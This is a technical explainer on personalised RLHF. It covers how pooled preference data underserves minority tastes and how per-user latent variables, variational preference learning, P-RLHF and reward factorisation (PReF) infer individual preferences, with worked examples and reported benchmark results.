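# Personalised RLHF with per-user latent preference variables: what the methods assume about users and how they fail

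## Why does training on pooled feedback fail people whose tastes differ?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict those choices by scoring each answer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. In the standard version, an answer gets the same score for everyone. Personalised RLHF makes the score depend on the person as well as the answer, usually by inferring a short list of numbers from the person's earlier choices to represent their tastes.

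RLHF is one stage of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches the format of questions and answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. RLHF mostly handles style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and reasonable people can want opposite things in these areas.

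### How the standard method works

An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. From many such marks developers train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

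P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that the first is chosen. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2.2 gives 0.9. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) summed over the whole dataset.

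The last step trains the policy, which is the usual word for the language model that writes the answers. The policy writes, the reward model scores, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the best possible policy under this rule:

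new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(β × score).

The constant β sets how heavily training weighs the score against the penalty. Because the score is in the exponent, a large β turns a small lead in score into a large shift in what the policy writes.

### What pooling does to a minority

Take a prompt with two candidate answers, one detailed and one concise. Of the people who use the system, 60% like detail and choose the detailed answer with probability 0.9. The other 40% like brevity and choose the detailed answer with probability 0.1. In the pooled data the detailed answer wins with probability

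0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

The reward model reproduces the 58% preference for the detailed answer by scoring it log(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32, higher than the alternative. This difference is wrong for both groups, since it should be log 9, or about 2.20, for the first and −2.20 for the second.

If the starting model writes each answer half the time, a policy trained on the pooled reward gives the detailed answer 58% of the time at β = 1, 83% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10. Users who prefer brevity get the same mix as everyone else. With a policy trained on their own reward at β = 5, they would get the detailed answer about once in 59,000 replies. The reward model's held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training for which it scores the chosen answer higher, is 90% for the majority, 10% for the minority and 58% overall.

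The pooled score differs from the average of what people want because the logistic curve flattens strong preferences before they are pooled. The average of the individual leads here is 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 2.20 = 0.44. Halpern and colleagues describe the general problem that two populations can produce identical choice frequencies and still differ in average reward, so no amount of pooled data is enough to recover the average.

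Other papers use nearly the same illustration. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supposes that 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, and concludes that no way of merging conflicting preferences is neutral between values. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe one user who wants formal answers and one who wants casual ones. Pooling their feedback gives the two styles about the same score, and neither user gets what they want.

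Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more than two answers, pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Borda count tends to favour answers that few people object to, so a bland answer can outrank a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike.

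Pooled feedback also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students, so their choices train the chatbot to mention it less. Poorer students then lose information that could decide whether they can afford college, while the majority gains only a little convenience, yet training gives each person's choices the same weight.

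Pooling does less harm when the prompt reveals the user's taste. People who want different things often ask different things, so a single model can learn to answer different kinds of question in different ways. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pooled training may personalise a little in this way. In its blind experiment, 530 people talked to a model trained on pooled preferences and to one that also had a learned representation of each person, and the second model had a marginal advantage. Pooling does harm in the worked example because people with opposite wishes send the same prompt.

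### Noise in one person, disagreement between people

A pooled probability of 0.58 can come from two firm and opposed groups, as above, or from a population in which everybody is close to indifferent and picks the detailed answer 58% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can represent the second kind of variation because it treats each choice as random, with probabilities set by a fixed score gap. When fitted to pooled data, it attributes all variation to this randomness.

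Repeated choices by the same person distinguish the indifferent population from the divided one. If everyone chooses twice, on two prompts that pose the same trade-off, a person's two choices match with probability 0.58² + 0.42², or 51%, in the indifferent population and 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, in the divided one. Halpern and colleagues report a similar formal result, that one comparison per person cannot distinguish universal indifference from an even split between strong opposing views, but two per person make the mix of types identifiable under mild structural conditions. This all assumes that a person's taste does not change between the two choices.

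So the only extra information needed is a record of which choices came from the same person. *PEBS* (2026), a proposal for correcting differences between raters, points out that the pooled objective used in standard training drops the index that identifies the annotator. Some datasets lack this record altogether. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used collection of 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, as having no breakdown by annotator.

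A partial remedy is to give every annotator a reliability number that multiplies the score gap. In the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a larger number means the annotator's choices track the shared reward more closely. This accounts for careless annotators but doesn't help the 40% who like brevity. They choose quite consistently but want the reverse, and no positive multiplier can turn a lead of 0.32 into one of −2.20.

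### Detecting disagreement without knowing whose it is

Siththaranjan and colleagues took a step towards a solution with distributional preference learning. Their starting point is "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example; the instructions the annotator was following are another. In place of a single score, their reward model outputs a spread of possible scores for each answer. In the simpler version the spread is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (here a width, no longer the logistic function), and the probability that A beats B is

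Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One pair of answers cannot pin down the widths, since many combinations give 0.58. Many pairs can. An answer that loses to weak rivals and beats strong ones more often than any fixed score allows ends up with a wide curve.

A test of this idea used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The test measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the answers accounts for; the rest is due to hidden context. With the version that models scores as a bell curve, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop revealed that something was missing, even though the model had no label for which instruction applied. A second version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, gave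 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since 0.53 is the result for mixed data in the first version and for harmlessness alone in the second, r² is useful for comparing datasets under one method but means little in isolation.

The method has two limits for personalisation. Its definition of hidden context includes random error in a single person's judgement, so a wide curve does not by itself prove that people disagree. The more basic limit is that each answer has one curve for all users. In the worked example, the method could at best show that scores for the detailed answer vary a great deal, and the result would be the same for a user who likes detail as for one who likes brevity. This gives a developer a reason to look closer, or to avoid contentious answers, but no way to give each user the right one.

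### The user variable

To say which user wants what, the reward model needs an input that differs between users. The user variable, or user latent, is a vector of numbers z that stands for one person's tastes. Nobody observes it directly; a learning algorithm works it out from the person's choices. The Bradley–Terry model keeps its form with z added:

P(A preferred to B, for this user) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

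In the worked example, z needs to be only one number, 1 for people who like detail and −1 for people who like brevity. If the detailed answer's lead is 2.20 × z, the formula now gives 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, and the remaining variation really is noise. In practice z has several components, and nobody names them in advance. The reward model learns from everyone's comparisons which kinds of difference between answers matter, and only z is personal. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer z with a neural network in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, and note that the only new requirement on the data is several comparisons from the same annotator.

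Three other routes to personalisation avoid such a variable.

Demographic labels are the oldest and crudest way to account for differences in taste. A system that conditions on age, sex or country treats everyone in a category alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries and placed their preferred answers on two broad scales of values, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four quadrants, and a country label would miss all of that variation.

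Deployed assistants typically personalise by putting a written profile of the user into the prompt. A person can read and correct this profile, unlike a vector of unlabelled numbers. But it can only hold tastes that somebody has put into words, and the model has to process it with every request. In PRISM-X, some participants got a model whose prompt held their demographic details, while others got one with a fuller profile that GPT-4o had written from their survey answers and past ratings. Kirk and colleagues found minimal differences between the two, which suggests that a richer description does not automatically improve the answers.

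The third route is to train a separate model, or a separate set of adjustable weights, for each user. This does not assume that people's tastes have anything in common, but each model must learn from one person's data alone. How much this limits the model depends on how much data that person supplies.

### The data, and how much of it each person gives

Four datasets recur in research on user variables. Two have simulated users and two have real ones.

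Poddar and colleagues built Pets as a minimal test in which two simulated users rank cats, dogs, birds and rabbits. The users agree on the best and worst animals but disagree about the middle two. An ordinary pooled reward model reached 95% held-out accuracy on the full dataset, but 63% on the subset where the users disagree. Overall accuracy can therefore be high without any personalisation if most comparisons are uncontroversial.

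UltraFeedback-P, from the same paper, adapts UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user cares about one quality and always picks the answer that scores higher on it. One version has two users and another has four. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agree or are undecided. With two users, the pooled model then scored 49.8% and distributional preference learning 49.6%. These results confirm the argument above but add little to it, because any single ranking of the remaining pairs that suits one user must be wrong for the other. Removing the other pairs also makes the simulated users agree far less often than real people do.

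*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recruited in late 2023. The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two touching on the participant's values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100 without seeing the number. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn. The models were told to stay within 50 words, which limits the influence of length on ratings but also makes a preference for detail hard to detect. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people.

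Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues collected it separately from their survey of 15,000 people, although later papers sometimes conflate the two. Annotators picked the best of four answers, and at least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly observe where people disagree.

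When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a language model in the usual way, in 60–80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values. People who want such an answer cannot show that preference by choosing among four that lack it. The researchers therefore had one model write several answers together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. In a test on PRISM's prompts, with an AI judge making the choices, fine-tuning on answers drawn in the usual way barely moved models towards a target value, while fine-tuning on the deliberately varied answers brought win rates of around 70–90% against the untuned model. Pooling is thus only part of the problem, because some tastes are never recorded in the data.

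A typical person supplies few choices. Zhang and colleagues put the median at 19 per participant in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Counts of pairs are higher, because one choice among four answers yields three pairs. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 225 pairs per person for 200 of Community Alignment's more active English-language annotators. Each simulated user supplies even fewer example choices, one to four in Pets and two to eight in UltraFeedback-P. The reward models in these experiments have from about a hundred million to several billion weights. Nineteen choices cannot determine that many weights for one person, but they might determine a handful of numbers if the model has already learned from other users' choices how to interpret those numbers.

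## How does variational preference learning infer a user's tastes from a few choices?

Suppose a new user may be one of two types, someone who likes detailed answers or someone who likes concise ones, and the two are equally likely. Both types choose the kind of answer they like with probability 0.9. The user sees one answer of each kind and picks the detailed one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this person likes detail rises from 0.5 to

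(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

If the user picks the detailed answer again on a second prompt, the probability rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. If the user picks the other answer instead, it falls back to 0.5.

The reward model predicts the next choice by averaging over the two types. The predicted probability that the user will choose the detailed response next is 0.5 before any choices, 0.82 after one detailed choice and 0.89 after two. Certainty about the type would raise it only to 0.9, so two consistent choices provide nearly everything the model can learn about this user.

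The calculation requires someone to list the types and work out how each one chooses. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, requires neither step. It replaces the list of types with a user variable z, and it trains a neural network called the encoder to do the inference previously done with Bayes' rule.

### Why Bayes' rule needs a substitute

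For a given z, each choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula with z as an extra input. Before the user has chosen anything, z follows a prior distribution, usually a standard bell curve for each component. The probability of a user's recorded choices is then an average over every value that z could take:

P(choices) = ∫ p(z) × ∏ σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) dz,

where the product runs over the user's comparisons. With two types, this integral is a sum of two terms. Here r is a neural network, and the integral has no formula. Adding it up numerically is hopeless as well. A grid of ten values for each of eight components has 100 million points, every further component multiplies that by ten, and the sum would have to start again after each training step because r has changed. Bayes' rule has the same integral in its denominator, so the exact posterior is out of reach too.

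The encoder approximates the exact posterior with a bell-shaped distribution q. It takes a user's choices and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each component of z. The bell shape is convenient, but it has only one peak. In the two-type example, the exact posterior after one detailed and one concise choice has two equal peaks. A single bell curve would put much of its weight between them, where the example has no users.

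### The training objective

The encoder and the reward model train together to maximise a quantity known as the evidence lower bound:

average of log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) over z drawn from q − KL(q ‖ p).

The average measures how well the reward model predicts the user's choice when given a z drawn from the encoder's distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior p. It is zero when they are identical and grows as q becomes narrower or shifts away from the prior's centre. Training therefore favours a confident or unusual description of a user only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the KL penalty.

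The two-type example illustrates the trade-off for a user who has made only one choice, picking the detailed answer. The exact log-probability of that choice is log 0.5, or −0.69. The table gives the objective for three distributions an encoder could output.

| Probability that the user likes detail | Fit | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.20 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.37 | −0.69 |
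| 1.0 | −0.11 | 0.69 | −0.80 |

The total is highest at 0.9, the value given by Bayes' rule, where it equals the exact log-probability. Any other distribution gives a lower total, so the total is a lower bound on the log-probability. Raising this bound improves the reward model's predictions and moves the encoder towards the correct posterior, without requiring the integral to be computed.

In Poddar and colleagues' version, the encoder reads a set of the user's earlier choices, called the context, and the fit term measures how well the model predicts a further comparison by the same user. The encoder therefore improves the fit term only by capturing information that carries over from some choices to others.

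In practice, a weight multiplies the KL penalty, and the standard form of the bound has a weight of 1. For simulated robots, Poddar and colleagues repeatedly moved the weight between 0 and 1 during training. For language models, they used 0.0001 on Pets and 0 on UltraFeedback-P, which produced the method's best-known language results. With a weight of 0, no penalty discourages the encoder from outputting very narrow distributions or placing users far from the prior, so the width of q is no longer a reliable measure of uncertainty.

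### How the language-model version works

A context of eight comparisons contains eight prompts and sixteen answers, which would make a very long input, so Poddar and colleagues compress it first. They run each prompt together with one answer through a pretrained language model and use its internal vector at the last token as an embedding, a numerical summary of the text. They compute these embeddings once and keep them fixed. Two other ways of summarising the text worked less well.

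A small network then turns each pair into one vector, using the embeddings of both answers and the record of which one the user chose. A self-attention layer combines these vectors, weighting each pair in light of the others. It accepts any number of pairs, so the same encoder can handle a user who has made two choices or eight. The encoder outputs the mean and standard deviation of each component of z.

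To score a new response, the system draws a z from this distribution, joins it to the response's embedding and passes the combined vector through another small network, which outputs the reward. Poddar and colleagues fine-tune the language model that produces the embedding with low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small number of added weights. Reward models usually need only one pass through the data, but this one needed more.

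Because z and the response go through the network together, z can change which features of a response raise its score. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a simpler connection, in which a linear function of z adds one fixed amount to option A's score and another to option B's, regardless of their content. This can help when A and B mean the same thing in every question, but it can't represent a preference for brevity when the shorter answer is sometimes A and sometimes B.

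The user variable z in these experiments has 512 components with GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama-2-7B. Eight either-or answers carry at most eight bits of information, far too little to set 512 numbers independently. The method can still work because the encoder's weights, learned from everyone's data, restrict the vectors it produces. In a plot of the vectors for the two-type version of UltraFeedback-P, users fall into two clusters, so the useful content of z for that dataset is close to a single bit.

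Training also needs many different contexts for the same user. Poddar and colleagues make four or eight copies of each labelled comparison and pair each copy with a fresh sample of the user's other answers. Otherwise, a large network could memorise which context accompanies which comparison, and the encoder would not have to learn what the user's different sets of answers have in common. Poddar and colleagues describe this resampling as essential on larger datasets with more users.

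### One reward scale and one policy for everybody

A reward model with a user variable z can rank responses correctly for each person and still be awkward to train a policy on, because different values of z can give rewards of very different sizes. Poddar and colleagues point out that rewards of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0, so choices don't determine the level of the rewards. The gap between rewards is also poorly determined when a simulated user always chooses consistently. A gap of 10 predicts the recorded choice with probability 0.99995 and a gap of 20 with probability 0.999999998, a difference too small to detect with any realistic amount of data. A policy trained on all users' rewards at once would then mostly serve the users whose rewards happened to be large.

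The remedy is to replace each raw reward with a probability. The new reward for a response is the average probability that this user would prefer it to the members of a comparison set:

scaled reward(A, z) = average over B of σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

The scaled reward always lies between 0 and 1. For example, one user's raw rewards for two options might be 2 and −2, and another's 20 and −20. If the comparison set consists of those same two options, the scaled rewards are 0.74 and 0.26 for the first user and 0.75 and 0.25 for the second. Scaling removes almost all of the tenfold difference, even if it reflected a real difference in how strongly the two users feel.

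In a simulated maze, this probability-based scaling produced more successful policies than leaving the rewards alone or dividing them by their maximum. Dividing by the average reward worked very badly. On a robot-arm task, where the training data contained no poor attempts, dividing by the maximum did about as well as the probability-based scaling.

The policy takes z as an input, so one policy can serve everyone. During training, the system draws a z from the prior for each recorded sequence of actions, computes the rewards under that z, and trains the policy to maximise them. For a new user, the encoder infers z from a few choices and the policy acts on it, without updating any weights.

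This procedure assumes that vectors drawn from the prior resemble those the encoder produces for actual users. The KL penalty encourages this match. If its weight is 0, as on UltraFeedback-P, nothing encourages the match, and a policy could spend its training on kinds of user that never occur. Poddar and colleagues did not run into this problem with language models because they trained only reward models in those experiments, and trained policies only for the simulated control tasks.

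### Choosing which questions to ask

Some comparisons reveal much more about a user than others. If both types in the opening example would choose the same answer, the choice leaves the probabilities at 0.5 and 0.5. If each type favours a different answer and picks it nine times out of ten, the choice reduces uncertainty about the type from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. Two such comparisons gain an average of 0.74 bits, less than twice as much because the second partly repeats the first.

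Poddar and colleagues select the set of questions whose answers have the highest mutual information with z, meaning they are expected to reduce uncertainty about z the most. They draw many candidate sets from the dataset, run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set, and keep the set with the highest mutual information. Two questions have 4 answer patterns and eight have 256, so the computation is manageable for short questionnaires. The selection happens once, after training, and every new user gets the same questions. A questionnaire that adapted to each answer could do better, but it would need more computation while the user waits.

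The method assumes that all patterns of answers are equally likely, which simplifies the calculation. This assumption is wrong for a question on which nearly everyone agrees, and the method could overrate such a question if the rare answer sharply changes the encoder's output.

In simulation, the selected questions gave the same policy performance as random ones with half as many queries. In an appendix, Poddar and colleagues describe a larger reduction, with about two selected questions matching about eight random ones. They suggest using the technique with language models but did not test it on them.

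### The 2024 results

The control experiments used simulated users with different goals. An agent navigated a maze to a user's preferred location, and a robot arm put a box in one of two places. A household robot placed a bowl in one of five locations, and a similar robot tidied a kitchen for users who sorted objects either by function or by material. Poddar and colleagues compared their method with a pooled reward model, distributional preference learning and an "oracle" given each user's true goal. They averaged results over five training runs.

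Policies trained with the user variable succeeded more often than those trained on either alternative reward model, and in the maze they came close to the oracle. The pooled policy in the maze went to a wrong goal, and the pooled reward model for the bowl favoured the desk, the place most users preferred. Policies with the user variable still did better when the maze had ten goals and when 100 users ranked the five places for the bowl in different orders. In the kitchen, accuracy depended on how many questions the robot asked, because answers about objects that everyone puts in the same place gave no information about the user.

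*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that reward model training failed in two other simulated environments, a humanoid robot and a robot in a kitchen, because the encoder began to output invalid numbers for the mean of z.

For language models, Poddar and colleagues measured held-out accuracy. The GPT-2 figures are averages over three runs, and the Llama-2-7B figures come from one.

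| Data and model | Pooled | Distributional | With user variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs, GPT-2 | 94.92% | 95.00% | 100% |
| Pets, disputed pairs, GPT-2 | 63.27% | 70.62% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, GPT-2 | 49.84% | 49.57% | 74.75% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, Llama-2-7B | 47.17% | 49.51% | 76.41% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types, GPT-2 | 53.48% | 52.92% | 61.49% |

In a separate check, both models were trained only on choices from users who value honesty. The pooled model reached 77.04% and the model with a user variable reached 77.16%, so the user variable did no harm where there was nothing to personalise. These results also suggest that about 77% is the limit for this kind of reward model, even when all users agree. The two-type results are close to that limit, so the encoder was probably identifying the type nearly every time. The four-type result is well below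 it, partly because two or more of the four types could give the same answer to a question in the context, which made the questions less informative.

These are historical results from small models, and the two-type task is easier than it looks. The simulated users follow their attribute scores without error, and the dataset leaves out pairs on which both types agree, so in principle a single answer is enough to identify the user's type. The questions also came from a fixed pool of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2-7B. An encoder could do well by learning what each answer to those 16 questions implies, without learning anything general about how people express a taste for honesty or helpfulness.

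Poddar and colleagues compare the pool to a survey that a deployed system might give its users, and the test is fair for that purpose. It doesn't show that the encoder could interpret choices made during an ordinary conversation, where the responses on offer are always new. Each "new user" at test time was a new set of choices from one of the user types in the training data, so the test didn't include any new types of user.

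They also simulated careless answers by training on clean data and then flipping a share of the answers in each test user's context. With a quarter of the answers flipped, the method still beat the pooled model, and longer contexts made it more robust. The two-type example shows why longer contexts help. Flipping a quarter of the answers at random reduces the probability that an answer matches the user's type from 0.9 to 0.7. Five agreeing answers then give a certainty of 0.986, just short of the 0.988 that two gave before. With half of the answers flipped, the context contains no information about the user, and accuracy fell to the pooled model's level. Independent flips are a mild form of noise, though. A person who always picks the first option, or whose mood affects a whole session, makes errors that longer contexts don't average out.

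Later tests were less favourable. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested the method on real people's choices, using Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. It predicted about 58% of choices on PRISM, with a margin of error of about two points, and 55–57% on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, with a margin of about six. Guessing would score 50%. Ryan and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard by keeping only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. Judges of the same two sizes, given no information about the user, scored 52–53% on PRISM. Some of the method's lead over them may come from training on PRISM-like data, which the judges did not have, rather than from inferences about individuals. Even the gain on simulated users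 did not appear in a later test. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found no improvement over the pooled model on UltraFeedback-P with Llama-3 models.

### A stored vector for each known user

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes P-RLHF, a simpler method that has no encoder. It learns a vector for each user in the training data along with the other weights, then looks up that vector by user ID. In one version, the vector is the sum of a generic part shared by all users and a personal offset. In another, it is a weighted mix of a few shared vectors.

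The vectors enter the language model as a soft prompt, a short run of learned vectors (ten in most of the experiments) placed before the embeddings of the user's words. Instead of training a separate reward model, Li and colleagues use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Each comparison is used twice, once with the user's own vector and once with the generic vector, which trains the generic vector to represent what people in general prefer. When they left out the second use, accuracy on new users fluctuated wildly during training.

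Li and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with summaries of Reddit posts and ten annotators. They replaced the annotators' real choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Their method was 91% accurate for these ten, compared with 59% for ordinary training. Accuracy rose most for the three who preferred shorter summaries, from 25% to 94%. For annotators outside the training data, both methods were 55% accurate.

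In the experiment, the trained model wrote nothing at all for the three annotators who liked short summaries. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour, because a simulated user who always picks the shorter text gives an empty one the highest reward. But a real reader who prefers short summaries still wants a summary. The comparisons showed that these annotators preferred shorter text, but not how short it should be, and training led the model to write less than any of the examples did.

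The mix of shared vectors reached 91% accuracy with five vectors but only 73% with two, and 51% for the minority, although the simulated population contained exactly two types. Two vectors are enough to represent two types, so the shortfall probably comes from training, which seems to find the right solution more easily with extra vectors.

On PRISM, GPT-4o played each user and compared the personalised answers with those of an ordinary model that had the same written information about the person. The personalised versions won 62–66% of 76 comparisons. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good models could each score more than 50%. Half of the twenty users were new to the system and had no personal vector, so it is hard to say how much the vectors contributed.

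The two designs differ most in how they handle a new user. Variational preference learning computes z from a handful of the user's choices in one pass through the encoder. If those choices are uninformative, its predictions are roughly the same as the pooled model's. P-RLHF assigns a new user the generic vector, perhaps with a written profile, and the result is close to ordinary training, as the two scores of 55% show. A personal vector requires further training on that user's data. Each of the ten simulated annotators supplied about 2,300 comparisons, while the median PRISM participant in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark supplied 22.

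P-RLHF has the advantage of having no encoder that could infer the wrong tastes from people's answers, and for a user with a long history it can store tastes that eight survey questions would miss. Other methods also store a vector for each user, but try to serve new users quickly by reducing it to a few weights on shared reward functions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) fits these weights from ten of a new user's responses.

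## How can each user be described as a mix of shared reward functions?

Reward factorisation writes each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few reward functions that all users share. A neural network reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs J numbers, φ₁ to φ_J, one for each of these base reward functions. The user variable is a list of J weights, w₁ to w_J, and the reward is the dot product of the two lists:

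r(x, y, w) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Jφ_J(x, y).

Suppose there are two base functions, one measuring detail and the other warmth. Response A scores 1 higher than response B on detail and 0.5 lower on warmth. For a user with weights (1.5, 0.2), A's reward minus B's is 1.5 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 1.4, so under the Bradley–Terry model the user chooses A with probability 0.80. For a user with weights (−1, 1), who likes warmth and dislikes detail, the difference is −1.5 and the probability of choosing A is 0.18.

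Because rewards are sums, a user's leads on some pairs determine their leads on others. If a second pair differs by +1 on warmth alone, and a third differs by +1 on detail and +0.5 on warmth, the third difference is the sum of the first two. Each user's lead on the third pair is therefore the sum of their leads on the first two. The first user's lead is 1.4 + 0.2 = 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83. The second user's lead is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. With J base functions, a user's leads on J suitably different pairs determine all their other leads. A single choice is only a noisy sign of a lead, so in practice a user has to make more than J choices.

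Recommender systems have long used the same idea to predict film ratings. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the older method as filling in a large table, which has a row for each user and a column for each item, by writing it as the product of two thin tables. A film service can store a column for every film, but nobody can list every possible prompt and response, so here a network computes the column from the text.

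A factorised reward combines the user variable with the response only by multiplication and addition, unlike the network in variational preference learning. Because of this, once the base functions are fixed, a new user's weights can be found by ordinary logistic regression, without an encoder, and every local optimum is also a global one.

### How PReF learns the base functions

Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization). They arrange the training choices in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. Training has to find the user weights and the base functions together. Because these are multiplied together, the loss has many local minima, and in some of them the user weights carry no information.

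To avoid these, PReF starts with a singular value decomposition, which breaks the matrix into simple patterns ranked by size. Each pattern is the product of one profile across users and one profile across pairs. PReF keeps the J largest patterns and divides the size of each equally between its two profiles. The user profiles become the first guess at the weights, and a network learns to reproduce the pair profiles from the text of the prompts and responses. PReF then adjusts the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Over ten training runs, results varied much more without the penalty, as did results for new users without the decomposition.

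The decomposition requires many users to judge the same pairs, but PRISM's participants each rated responses in their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had a language model play 50 of the participants for each prompt, which produced about 110,000 choices, or 3% of the full matrix. In their other dataset, Attributes, 84 simulated users all judge the same 100 pairs, and each user has two traits, such as a taste for concise or formal answers. PReF therefore learned its base functions from simulated choices on both datasets.

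Using more base functions (a larger J) can capture finer differences in taste but requires more answers from each user. On the PRISM-based data, with 40 choices per user, accuracy hardly improved beyond six base functions. Shenfeld and colleagues used six on this data and eight on Attributes.

On Attributes, an AI judge compared personalised answers with the starting model's. PReF's answers won 77% of the time after a new user had made 5 choices, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Answers from variational preference learning won 78%, 80% and 80% of the time, so its encoder did as well as PReF's regression after 5 choices but improved less with more. A separate reward model for each user needed more than 500 comparisons from that user to reach its full accuracy. PReF's answers also did well in a small study with human volunteers.

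### Choosing each question from the answers so far

PReF picks the next question by asking how wrong its current prediction could be. For each candidate pair, it considers all the weight vectors that remain plausible given the user's answers, and finds the largest amount by which the lead could differ from the current estimate. Up to a constant, that amount is

√(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ), with H = Σ p(1 − p) ΔₛΔₛᵀ + βI.

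Δ is the difference between the candidate responses on the base functions, Δₛ is the same difference for a past question s, p is the predicted probability of choosing the first response in that question, and β is the strength of the penalty on the weights. H sums the information from past questions in each direction.

Suppose a user has answered four questions in which the responses differed by 1 on detail and not at all on warmth, and chose the more detailed response twice. The estimated weight on detail is 0, so p is 0.5 each time. With β = 0.1, the entry in H for detail is 4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the entry for warmth is 0.1. The uncertainty is √(1/1.1) = 0.95 for another question about detail and √(1/0.1) = 3.16 for one about warmth, so PReF asks about warmth next. PReF can also generate a suitable pair by steering one response up and the other down along the most uncertain direction.

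In simulation, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The sequence of questions differs between users, unlike the fixed questionnaire that Poddar and colleagues designed for variational preference learning. The method takes little computation because each answer changes only a handful of weights.

### Weights that form a blend

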